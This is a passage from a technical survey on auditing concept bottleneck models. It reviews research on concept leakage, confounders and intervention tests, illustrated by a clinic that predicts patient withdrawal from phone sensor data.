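| | New attribute detected | Replaced attribute correctly scored as absent | Accuracy on ordinary bird photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint training | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
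| CBM with a separate network for each concept | 0.39% | 100% | 79.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The standard CBMs missed most of the new attributes, and in nearly half the pictures they predicted the attribute that had been removed. They seem to have inferred the attributes from the species. The pictures are synthetic, which may have lowered the models' accuracy a little, but people had no trouble with them. On the ordinary photographs, the standard CBMs matched the labels better than people did, which makes sense if the labels describe the species and not the individual photograph.

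The CBM with separate networks apparently answered "absent" almost every time. Because most attributes are absent from most birds, it still scored 79.4% on the ordinary test. It also scored perfectly on the replaced attributes, so an auditor should always test both whether g detects a concept that is present and whether it rejects one that is absent.

The results are similar when whole species are new. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, used computer-drawn birds, with each species defined by a combination of five parts. They left 10 of the 50 species out of training, although every variant of every part appeared on some other species. On the species used in training, a jointly trained CBM identified each part with 94% to 99% accuracy. On the new ones, accuracy fell to 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. When the model misidentified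 a part, it often chose the variant that usually accompanied another part of the same bird.

The most important rare combination for the clinic to test is a walk without the phone. A long day of little movement with the phone in a pocket is also worth testing, because it helps distinguish inactivity from leaving the phone behind.

### Changing what should not matter

An auditor can also change a part of the input that is irrelevant to the concept and check whether the score changes. In an early study, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used attribution maps and found that the score for "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird, and that the maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. They cautioned that the mapping methods might be unsuited to concepts, a problem that changing the input directly avoids.

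Raman and colleagues define the local region of a concept as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine it, for example the tail for "tail colour". They propose three measures of whether g uses anything outside this region:

- *Locality leakage* is the largest change in the score that anyone can cause by altering only the input outside the local region, averaged over the concepts. Despite the name, it concerns the evidence behind a score and not surplus information in it. For concept j and input x, it is the maximum of |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)| over all inputs x′ that match x inside the region.
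- *Locality intervention* uses the same difference, but x′ must be a real example from the dataset with the same true value of concept j.
- *Locality masking* compares the change in the score when someone covers the local region with the change when they cover the region of an unrelated concept. The first should be large and the second close to zero.

They tested locality leakage on pictures of triangles and squares in which each shape varied independently, so no shape gave any information about another. Networks with seven layers recognised every shape perfectly, but their locality leakage was above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shallower networks scored lower, but never below 0.4. Locality leakage is a severe test because it allows changes that would never occur in practice. Carrying a phone is an everyday change, so the other two measures are more relevant to the clinic.

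In bird photographs, covering the part a concept describes changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. A bird with its tail covered still got the same score for tail colour, presumably because the model inferred the colour from the head and body. In photographs of everyday objects, the difference was larger (0.144 against 0.095) but still much smaller than the concept names would lead a reader to expect.

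Small changes in concept scores can have large effects on the label. When Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) covered the background of bird photographs in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, a standard CBM's concept accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.3%, while its species accuracy fell from 65.3% to 36.0%. These figures come from a single training run, and some of the drop may be because a bird on a blank background looks odd. Still, an auditor who saw only the drop in concept accuracy would underestimate how much the background mattered.

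Masking is riskier with sensor data. If the auditor blanks out an hour of motion readings, the data look like a phone on a desk or a gap in the recording, which are both confounders on the clinic's list. It seems better to use changes that could really happen. To test for the time of day, the auditor can shift the timestamps by a few hours and leave the motion data alone. To test for phone-carrying, a few patients could walk the same route twice, once with the phone in a pocket and once with it at home, and the auditor could use data from a watch to check that the walks were alike. If the walking score drops from 1 to 0 when the phone is at home, the score depends on whether the patient is carrying the phone.

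The clinic can also apply the idea behind locality intervention to its existing data by comparing pairs of days that have the same watch label but differ in carrying. The average difference is probably more useful than the maximum, since a single faulty watch reading could produce a maximum of 1.

### Exchanging label predictors between models

Another test is whether a score has the same meaning in separately trained models. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five CBMs from different random starting points and paired each model's concept predictor with the other models' label predictors. If "red" means the same thing in every model, accuracy should hardly change.

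On pictures of coloured shapes, accuracy after the exchange depended on λ, the weight on the concept labels. With λ = 0.01, the original pairs were 99.6% accurate and the exchanged pairs only 20.5%, so each model had evidently developed its own encoding. With λ = 1, both figures were 100%. On birds, also with λ = 1, the exchange reduced accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%.

The bird result shows that the models agree with one another, but they could all be measuring the wrong thing. Bader and colleagues' results suggest that models with the same kind of labels often infer attributes from the species, and five models trained on the same photographs would probably all learn to do so. The clinic could be misled in the same way. Every g trained on phone data would learn R, every f would learn to predict from R, and exchanging them would not reduce accuracy.

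The test is more useful if the replacement score comes from a different sensor. An f trained on R is right on 75.5% of days, but its accuracy drops to 65% if the auditor gives it the true walking values from the watch instead. More accurate concept values should normally help, or at least do little harm, so the 10.5-point drop suggests that f was using something in the phone-based score other than walking.

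### Better labels, more varied data and narrower inputs

Some researchers argue that these failures come mostly from the datasets. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained CBMs on pictures of three playing cards, with one concept for each card in the deck. When the cards appeared in many combinations, attribution maps typically placed 70% to 80% of the positive evidence for a concept on the correct card. When each poker hand always contained the same three cards, the training data gave no way to match each label to its card. Most concepts then did not depend mainly on their own card, although concept accuracy was 99.99%.

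This is good evidence that varied combinations help when the labels are accurate and the evidence is clearly visible. The results on chest x-rays were less clear. The maps for different concepts differed, but at best just under 40% of the positive evidence fell inside the areas that radiologists had marked. Raman and colleagues also found that more varied combinations in training reduced the locality intervention measure on all three of their datasets. The common techniques of early stopping, penalizing large weights and training on deliberately altered pictures could not bring locality leakage to a low level without reducing accuracy.

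If the training data contains a few examples of the rare combinations, developers can give them more weight in training. When Heidemann and colleagues did this for the many-faceted ball at a correlation of 0.94, accuracy on uncorrelated pictures rose from 71.9% to 80.6%.

Weighting would not help the clinic, because the phone's data contain no evidence of the walks it missed. If training counted each walk taken without the phone more than about 1.3 times as heavily as an ordinary example, the best guess on all 400 phoneless days would change from "did not walk" to "walked". The score would then be wrong on 225 days instead of 175. It would also make walking look like a sign of withdrawal, since 410 of the 775 days scored as walks would be withdrawn days.

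Another approach is to restrict what g can use. Ngo and colleagues gave each part of the bird its own reader, which received only a cropped picture of that part. On the new species, these readers were at least 98% accurate. The system named a species only if the readings matched exactly one entry in a table. It named a species for only 52% of the pictures, and was wrong on 0.4% of those, compared with 93% for the joint CBM. On real traffic signs, the same approach reduced the error rate among the signs it named from 99.8% to 67%, which is still far too high to be useful.

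Concept scores with narrow inputs also need good labels. Saralajew and colleagues restricted each score to small patches of the photograph but kept the species-level labels. The scores for body, wing and tail often relied on patches of the head, where the species is presumably easiest to recognise.

The clinic could similarly withhold the clock, the weekday and the phone model from the part of g that scores walking. Those confounders could then no longer affect the score directly, although motion patterns may still reveal the time of day. Phone-carrying would still affect the score, because the motion data depend on it. To address this, the clinic could add the watch as an input for every patient. It could instead have g return "unknown" when the phone was probably not on the patient, much as the readers in Ngo and colleagues' work report a part as unseen when they can't find it. But "unknown"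 would itself be a strong clue to withdrawal, so the clinic would have to withhold the prediction on such days and miss 70% of the days it wants to find. If it can accept neither option, it should at least rename the concept "phone recorded a 30-minute walk", which is what R measures.

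## Testing for confounder information hidden in the concept scores

Suppose the clinic adds the watch as an input for every patient. The concept predictor g can now detect walks without the phone, so its walking score could pass every accuracy check. But the phone's step count may still raise the score slightly, as in this example.

| Kind of day | Walking score | Not withdrawn | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
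| Walked, phone carried | 0.95 | 315 | 60 |
| Walked, phone left behind | 0.60 | 35 | 140 |
| Did not walk, phone carried | 0.40 | 135 | 90 |
| Did not walk, phone left behind | 0.05 | 15 | 210 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the score classifies walking correctly on all 1,000 days. But each of the four values belongs to one combination of walking and carrying, so the exact score also reveals whether the patient had the phone. The label predictor f can exploit this leakage.

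Predicting withdrawal from the true walking value alone is at best 65% accurate. If f's cut-off is moved to 0.8, f labels a day withdrawn unless the patient both walked and carried the phone, and it is right on 75.5% of days. A more flexible f can label days with scores of 0.95 or 0.40 as ordinary and days with scores of 0.60 or 0.05 as withdrawn, which is right on 80% of days. The model then predicts withdrawal entirely from whether the patient carried the phone, even though its only concept is "walked at least 30 minutes" and its concept accuracy is 100%.

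### The early experiments

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when the concepts are useless for the task. They took pictures of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained g on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were always false, so their true values couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a label predictor trained on g's two scores was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. g had finished training before the odd and even labels were used, so joint training did not cause the leakage.

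A soft score can contain information beyond the concept itself because it depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. Some digits look slightly more like a four than others do, so the score gives a clue to which digit the input shows.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and defined the label as whether at least two were positive. They jointly trained a CBM with concepts for only two of the numbers. It reached an AUC of 0.999, although a network given the true values of those two concepts reached only 0.875. Each of the two concept scores predicted whether the third number was positive with an AUC of about 0.75, instead of the 0.5 expected if the score contained only its own concept. Phone-carrying could enter the clinic's scores in the same way if the clinic left it off the list of concepts. Adding a spare unit without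 a label didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't reliably learn the missing concept.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how two concept scores can together encode the class. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but if g scores "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, f can distinguish them by comparing the two scores. In the paper's bird experiments, a jointly trained model with little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01) identified the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 attributes right in only 0.1%. A model that passed only yes/no values to f identified the species correctly in 79.5% of photographs and got all the attributes right in 68.0%.

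### Measuring the extra information

Two measures published in 2025 express leakage in terms of entropy, which here means uncertainty in bits. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, calculate how much the scores ĉ reduce uncertainty about the label y for someone who already knows the true concept values c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

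In the running example, half the days are labeled withdrawn, so the label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether the patient walked reduces this to 0.93 bits, and knowing the exact concept score reduces it to 0.66 bits. The leakage is therefore 0.27 bits, about four times the 0.07 bits that walking provides.

With real data, the auditor has to estimate these quantities. Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers to predict the label, one from c and the other from c and ĉ together, then compare how much probability each assigns to the correct labels. They tested this on artificial data with 30 controlled levels of leakage, between 500 and 10,000 examples, and 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true leakage. XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, was the most reliable classifier. Some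 estimates were negative, although the true amount of information cannot be, so a clinic with a few hundred labelled days should expect a lot of noise.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information about the label in concept score i, as a share of the label's entropy:

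CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two concept scores hold about each other:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

CTL is also 0.27 in the running example, but the two measures of label leakage can differ. CTL can be zero if a score loses information about walking and gains the same amount about the phone. The measure from Makonnen and colleagues would still detect the gain, because both of its classifiers receive the true walking value.

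Parisini and colleagues give an example of what ordinary accuracy figures miss. They trained two CBMs on pictures of 3D shapes, and both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When they replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model still did as well as a label predictor trained on the true values, while the other fell short by 67 percentage points. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

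The shortfall isn't a complete check either. In the running example, the flexible f would presumably treat a true value of 1 like 0.95 and a true value of 0 like 0.05. Its accuracy would drop from 80% to 65%, the highest possible using only the true walking value, so the shortfall would be zero despite the leakage. Parisini and colleagues likewise conclude that poor performance with true values proves leakage, but good performance doesn't rule it out.

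Debole and colleagues use a simpler measure. They order the concepts from the least to the most correlated with the label, then compare how well linear classifiers predict the label from the true values of the first few concepts and from the scores for those concepts. A linear classifier can place only one cut-off on the walking score, so it would learn the rule that is right on 75.5% of days but not the one that is right on 80%.

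Low leakage scores can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard CBM and 0.002 for another design, ECBM. ECBM's score is lower only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Scores from different papers may not be comparable. For example, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) normalises ICL differently.

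### What increases leakage

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to test several suspected causes.

Soft concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves, and they tend to leak more of it when their values are less constrained. Unbounded logits leaked more than probabilities did at the same high weight on the concept labels.

Joint training rewards g for putting information about the label into the scores. Leakage fell as the weight λ on the concept labels increased, but it did not reach zero. Above about λ = 10, the models sometimes failed to learn the task properly or began to leak more.

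When the concept list is incomplete, the model can improve its predictions by encoding other information about the label in the concept scores. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed a large share of the concepts. Havasi and colleagues measure completeness as the information about the label in the true concepts, divided by the information about it in the concepts and the input together. In the running example, completeness is 0.07/0.34, so walking provides only about a fifth of the available information about withdrawal, and phone-carrying provides the rest.

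A flexible f can use more of the information already in the scores, which is how accuracy rises from 75.5% to 80% in the running example. But a linear f can increase leakage in joint training if the true relation between concepts and label isn't linear, because g then has to encode the missing part in the scores. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 7 of 9 such comparisons.

### Predicting the confounder from the scores

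CTL and similar measures can show that a score contains extra information about the label, but not what that information is. The clinic suspects phone-carrying in particular, so it can test directly whether the behaviour scores reveal it. It trains one classifier to predict D, whether the patient carried the phone, from the true behaviour concepts, and another to predict D from the scores for the same concepts. If the second classifier does much better, the scores contain information about phone-carrying that the true concepts don't.

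| Information used to predict phone-carrying | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess "carried") | 60% | 0.50 |
| True walking value | 60% | 0.59 |
| Soft walking score, one cut-off for accuracy | 82.5% | 0.84 |
| Soft walking score, flexible classifier | 100% | 1.00 |
| "Phone recorded a 30-minute walk", yes or no | 77.5% | 0.81 |

The comparison with true values is necessary because walking and carrying the phone are related in real life. Even a perfect walking score would predict phone-carrying slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. The last row shows the hard, confounded score from the phone-only model, which also fails the test. The test therefore detects both leakage in a correct score and errors that depend on the phone.

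The test resembles the oracle impurity score, an older measure that compares how well a concept's score and its true value predict the other concepts. Parisini and colleagues found this measure unreliable. It was well above zero even for models that used hard values, and it varied between runs, because each run trains new networks. The clinic can reduce these problems with the following precautions.

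1. Leave the "phone carried" score out of the inputs, since it is supposed to reveal phone-carrying.
2. Use days from patients who weren't in g's training data, and keep separate patients for testing the classifiers.
3. Use a flexible classifier, such as XGBoost, and repeat the training several times.
4. Test each behaviour score separately and then all of them together, because several scores may each hold a small part of the information.

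The test is also worth running with the second classifier given the true concept values as well as the scores. This estimates I(D; ĉ | c), the measure from Makonnen and colleagues with phone-carrying in place of the label. In the running example it is 0.95 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the phone that remains once walking is known.

A positive result shows that f could use the information, but not that it does. The auditor can get closer to determining whether it does by measuring the label leakage again with the true value of D added to both classifiers. In the running example, the leakage drops from 0.27 bits to zero, so phone-carrying explains all the extra information about withdrawal. If some leakage remained, the scores would probably contain another confounder, and the auditor could repeat the test with the weekday or the phone model.

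### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to pass only yes/no values to f. In the running example, a cut-off of 0.5 removes all the leakage and lowers accuracy from 80% to 65%. The clinic can recover the 15 points by adding an accurate "phone carried" concept, which makes the reliance visible. But the clinic has to choose the cut-off that best predicts walking. The cut-off that best predicts withdrawal would be between 0.60 and 0.95, which would turn the score back into "phone recorded a 30-minute walk".

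Hard values can also leak information when there are many of them. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by randomly dividing pictures of digits into "yes" and "no" groups. As they added more of these concepts, the hard values became better at predicting whether a digit was odd or even, though soft scores always did better.

Havasi and colleagues reduced the accuracy lost by using hard values with an autoregressive concept predictor, which uses its earlier concept predictions as inputs to later ones. It can learn, for instance, that an animal with fur won't have scales. They tested it on bird images and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. For the patients, the models predicted a warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever".

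| Model | Birds: species correct | Birds: all concepts correct | Hospital: score correct | Hospital: all concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training (λ = 0.1) | 82.7% | 47.9% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% | 46.6% | 38.7% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% | 48.5% | 41.0% |

The autoregressive models took roughly five to seven times as long to train as the soft models, which is manageable for a clinic with seven concepts. A bigger concern for an audit is that g may use its phone prediction when it predicts walking. Putting the behaviour concepts first in the sequence would at least prevent this direct use.

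Almudévar and colleagues keep the scores soft but add a penalty for anything in a score that the concept label can't predict. For a yes/no concept, the penalty pulls every "yes" score towards one fixed value and every "no" score towards another. The scores of 0.95 and 0.60 would move closer together, making the phone harder to detect. The penalty can't help when the phone's data contain no evidence of the walk, because g then can't predict which of the two values is right.

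Using fewer concepts can reduce or increase leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that random concepts can keep categories separable once their number is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions in the image embedding. Scores for a short list of concepts can therefore carry less accidental information. But Makonnen and colleagues generally found higher leakage with 50 concepts than with 200, and suggest that the smaller bottleneck may be why. Removing irrelevant concepts is probably safe, but removing relevant ones makes the list incomplete and can increase leakage.

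*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to remove a confounder when hundreds of concepts can carry it. The paper's models recognised 200 activities, such as frying, in 20,792 photographs of men and women. A language model suggested the concepts, most of which were objects or places, and a vision-language model scored them. The bottleneck hardly reduced bias amplification, which is how much more information about gender a model's predictions contain than the true activity labels would at the same level of performance.

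| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| CBM with sparse weights | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| CBM using only the highest concept scores for each picture | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| The same CBM with adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29% |

In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict gender from the model's output, while the model learns to make that prediction harder. This worked better than the other methods but needs gender labels, just as a clinic would need labels for phone-carrying.

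Tong and colleagues also trained the CBM to predict gender from its concept scores, which is close to the direct test above. The concepts with the largest weights included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay" and "a mat". They had no true concept values for comparison, so they couldn't separate leakage from real differences in what appeared in the photographs. When they removed the concepts that a language model rated as most biased and retrained the model, bias did not fall. They suspect that the new model got the same information from other scores.

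Confounder information hidden in the concept scores is easy to miss, as one photograph shows. The model correctly labelled it "frying" using 332 concepts, and the largest contributions came from sensible ones such as "a stove". When only the 25 largest contributions were kept, the label changed to "cooking". The other 307 were individually small, but together they were about as large as the top eight combined.

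### Whether leakage is always a fault

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as harmful. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck reduces accuracy, and people are unlikely to use an inaccurate model even if it is easy to interpret. In one experiment with only 22 concepts, a strict CBM identified bird species with 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the strict model's.

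He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the extra units z hold all the information about the label that the concepts lack, that is, I(y; z | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). *Localization* means that the information each concept provides about the label stays in the part of the bottleneck that people change when they correct that concept. To encourage both, he adds a training loss that rewards f for predicting well when it receives the true concept values. With this loss, the model with 500 extra units improved when people corrected its concepts.

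Later work weakens the case. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. They also trained bird models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Even with the additional loss, predictions were at some point worse than before any correction in 91.2% of these sequences, though the worst increase in loss averaged only 0.005. Another loss, which penalises each harmful step during training, reduced the share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%.

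Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is reasonable for someone who wants an accurate model that people can correct. He accepts as legitimate the concern that leakage helps a model learn shortcuts, but he considers it a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to disprove it. For an audit, this concern is the main one. If the clinic's only concept is walking, the missing information about withdrawal is whether the patient carried the phone, so the extra units can meet the sufficiency condition only by encoding the confounder.

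For each bird species, he compared the five largest weights in the strict model with the five largest in the leaky model, which has 500 extra unlabelled units. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two strict models trained from different random starting points. He takes this as a sign that the leaky model uses the concepts properly. But an auditor who looked only at the largest weights would see two nearly identical models, even though the extra units raised accuracy by 26 percentage points.

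## Measuring how much the prediction depends on each concept

Once the concept scores have passed these checks, the auditor can measure how much the label predictor f uses each score. The usual methods are reading the weights in f, overwriting a score by hand, shuffling a score between days, and retraining f on only some of the concepts. These methods measure different things, and correlated concepts can make any of them misleading.

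To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the clinic has fixed the faults described so far. Its patients wear watches, its bottleneck has only two concepts, and g gives the correct yes/no value for both walking (A) and phone-carrying (D).

### The weights of a linear label predictor

A logistic regression fitted to the 1,000 days gives

log-odds of "withdrawn" = 2.64 − 3.04 D − 1.25 A.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The model labels a day withdrawn when they are above 0, a probability above 50%. On days without the phone or a walk, the odds of withdrawal are 210 to 15, or 14, so the log-odds are ln 14 = 2.64. The odds are 21 times as high on days without the phone as on days with it (350 to 50, against 150 to 450), which gives the phone a weight of ln 21 = 3.04. For walking, the ratio is 3.5, as before, which gives a weight of ln 3.5 = 1.25.

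A weight gives the change in the log-odds when one concept rises by one unit and the others stay the same, so its size depends on the unit. If the clinic recorded gaps in minutes instead of hours, the weight on missing data would be 60 times smaller. The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its concept. This gives 1.49 for carrying and 0.62 for walking, much the same ratio as before because both concepts vary about equally. Scaling matters more for rare concepts. A weight of 3 on a phone model that appears on 2% of days shrinks to 0.42, which is a fair measure of its average effect but hides how strongly it affects predictions for the few patients who own that phone.

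Correlated concepts make weights hard to interpret. Suppose the clinic adds another concept, "phone moved with the wrist", which happens to agree with "phone carried" every day. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. The weights could be −3.04 and 0, −1.52 each, or −5.04 and +2, and the predictions would be the same. With an even split, each phone concept would seem only slightly more important than walking.

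A linear model can also give weight to a concept that has no effect on the output, because that concept corrects for the nonlinear effect of another. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the output depends only on one score, c₁. The output stays at 0 until c₁ reaches 0.5 and then rises in a straight line. A second score, c₂, has no effect on the output, but it falls from 1 to 0 as c₁ rises from 0 to 0.5. A linear model explains about 80% of the variation in the output with c₁ alone and 94% with both scores. Without the noise in the example, the output would equal 10c₁ + 5c₂ − 5 exactly, so c₂ would get half the weight of c₁.

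Their alternative, the Hoeffding CBM, gives each concept a curve instead of a weight. It derives the curves from decision trees so that a concept with no information of its own should get a flat curve. To test this, they added a degraded, noisy copy of every concept in eight image datasets and let each model use about five concepts per category. The copies made up 35% to 78% of the concepts a linear f selected, but only 0% to 24% of those the Hoeffding CBM selected. The method doesn't prevent a concept's score from carrying information about the label that the concept doesn't name, so the clinic would still need the leakage tests.

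In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested several importance measures on ordinary networks trained on simulated images, where they knew how much each concept mattered. Linear probes examine each concept separately, and the importance they gave to irrelevant concepts rose 8- to 12-fold as the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6. The running example has a mild version of this problem. Walking has a correlation of 0.18 with the predicted class, but the next calculation shows that it never changes that class.

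ICON instead divides the variation in a network's internal values among all the concepts and the label at once, and assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor. ICON was the most accurate method inside the network. Scaled regression weights gave irrelevant concepts several times as much importance as ICON did, even when those concepts were uncorrelated with anything else. An older measure, partial R², takes the variation that all the other concepts leave unexplained and calculates the share that one concept explains. It did slightly better than ICON on the network's final output, which is a single number. The output of f is also a single number, so partial R² may be enough for the clinic.

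A weight also doesn't reflect how accurate the concept score is. In *Measuring What Matters*, CBMs sort cartoon robots into two types. Having knees helps to distinguish the types, but g could not detect knees better than chance. Forcing the weight on knees to zero made the model more accurate, because f had been relying on a useless score.

### Concept interventions

The table shows the predicted probability of withdrawal before and after the auditor changes each concept to its opposite, leaving the other alone.

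| Kind of day | Days | Original | Carrying changed | Walking changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone carried, walked | 375 | 16% | 80% | 40% |
| Phone carried, did not walk | 225 | 40% | 93% | 16% |
| Phone left behind, walked | 175 | 80% | 16% | 93% |
| Phone left behind, did not walk | 225 | 93% | 40% | 80% |

Changing "phone carried" moves the predicted probability across 50% on all 1,000 days, while changing "walked" never does. The model's yes/no output therefore depends only on whether the patient carried the phone, even though "walked" has a noticeable weight. The model is 80% accurate, compared with 65% for the best rule based on walking alone, but its reliance on phone carrying is a fault for a clinic that claims to measure activity.

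The auditor should also report the changes in probability, because the number of days that change class depends on the cut-off. On average, changing "phone carried" moves the probability by 59 percentage points and changing "walked" moves it by 20. Suppose the clinic lowers the cut-off to 30% to miss fewer withdrawn days. The model then finds 440 of the 500 withdrawn days instead of 350, but also raises 185 false alarms instead of 50. Changing "walked" now alters the class on 600 days and changing "phone carried" alters it on 550. The model's weights are the same, but an auditor who counted only changes of class would conclude that walking matters slightly more.

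Koh and colleagues used interventions mainly to correct a model's mistakes. On the knee x-rays, replacing 2 of the 10 concept scores with radiologists' values reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections are less useful for an audit, because entering the correct value for a score that is already right doesn't change the prediction, however much f depends on that score. The clinic's auditor therefore has to enter wrong values on purpose. Huang and colleagues tried both correct and wrong values, and point out that a model that bypasses its bottleneck should respond less to either.

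A response to an intervention can come from leakage instead of the named concept. In the previous section's example, a walk without the phone had a score of 0.60, and an f with a cut-off of 0.8 labelled the day withdrawn. If the auditor replaces 0.60 with 1, the concept value is still "walked", but the label changes. *Measuring What Matters* describes a useful control, replacing each score with the model's own yes/no answer. In CBMs trained on automatically generated concepts, this reduced accuracy by about as much as entering the true values did, so the models had evidently relied on information in the exact scores.

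When several concepts describe the same thing, the auditor needs to change them together. When the two identical phone concepts split the weight evenly, changing only one alters the class on 400 days instead of 1,000. For the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues grouped attributes such as "red wing" and "black wing" and replaced the whole group at once. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correlated concepts may need several interventions, and that some designs therefore model the links between concepts. Updating linked concepts automatically helps someone who is correcting a prediction, but an auditor who wants to isolate one concept should switch these updates off.

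Some edits also create impossible days, such as when the auditor enters "phone carried" for a day with 24 hours of missing data. The training data probably contain no such combination, so f's prediction for it is not very informative.

### What an intervention does not show

Koh and colleagues emphasise that an intervention changes a concept only inside the model. The large change in the prediction when "phone carried" is altered therefore doesn't mean that reminding the patient to take the phone would make them more sociable.

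An intervention may not even show how the model's output would change if the patient really carried the phone. Suppose the clinic applies this f to a walking score based only on the steps the phone counts. If the patient walks without the phone, the model detects neither carrying nor walking and gives a probability of 93%. Changing "phone carried" by hand reduces this to 40%. But if the patient had actually taken the phone, it would also have recorded the walk, and the probability would have been 16%. To measure that effect, the clinic has to change the sensor data, for example by having the patient repeat a walk with and without the phone.

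### Permuting one concept

To permute a concept, the auditor shuffles its scores between days, which keeps the overall mix of values but breaks their link with the label and the other concepts. The drop in performance measures how much the model's performance depends on that link. For example, shuffling the robots' "knees" scores would probably reduce performance very little, because those scores were already no better than chance. An intervention instead measures how much the output changes, whether or not the change is useful.

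In the running example, shuffling "phone carried" lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%, and shuffling "walked" leaves it at 80%. Accuracy again does not reflect the effect of "walked" on the probabilities. Log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, is more sensitive. It rises from 0.66 bits to 0.75 when the auditor shuffles "walked", and to 1.27 when the auditor shuffles "phone carried". The model with "phone carried" shuffled does worse than a model that always predicts 50%, which would score 1 bit, because it is often confidently wrong.

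Duplicate concepts also make this test misleading. Shuffling one of the two identical phone concepts leaves the other intact, and accuracy falls only to 72%. Shuffling both with the same reordering produces the full drop to 50%.

Shuffling also often creates many impossible combinations of concepts at once. One way to avoid this is to shuffle only between days that are similar in other respects, such as the amount of missing data. This measures what a concept contributes beyond the concepts held similar, so the drop will be smaller if those concepts carry much of the same information. A small drop under this stricter test therefore isn't evidence that the model ignores phone-carrying in general.

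### Retraining with only some of the concepts

The auditor can also train a new f on the behaviour concepts alone and another on the nuisance concepts alone. In the running example, the first is 65% accurate and the second 80%, and using both groups also gives 80%. This comparison measures what each group can contribute. It doesn't directly show what the original f uses, because a new f can make the same predictions from different concepts. For example, if the clinic dropped one of two duplicate phone concepts and retrained f, accuracy wouldn't fall, even if the original f relied on the dropped concept.

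Setting the contribution of "phone carried" to zero and keeping the rest of f makes the model look more dependent on the phone than retraining f without that concept does. Zeroing leaves log-odds of 2.64 − 1.25 A, which are positive on every day, so the model would label all 1,000 days withdrawn and be right on half of them. Retraining on walking gives log-odds of 0.69 − 1.25 A and 65% accuracy, because the constant can adjust.

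In one test by Bénard and colleagues, most training pictures of beds included cats, and the test pictures had dogs instead. When they zeroed the "cat" concept without retraining, a linear CBM's accuracy on beds fell from 78% to 0%, while their Hoeffding CBM's fell from 87% to 82%. They take this as evidence that the linear model relied entirely on the shortcut. The model surely relied on the shortcut to some extent, but part of the drop could again come from a constant that no longer fitted.

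### Bird concepts and background concepts

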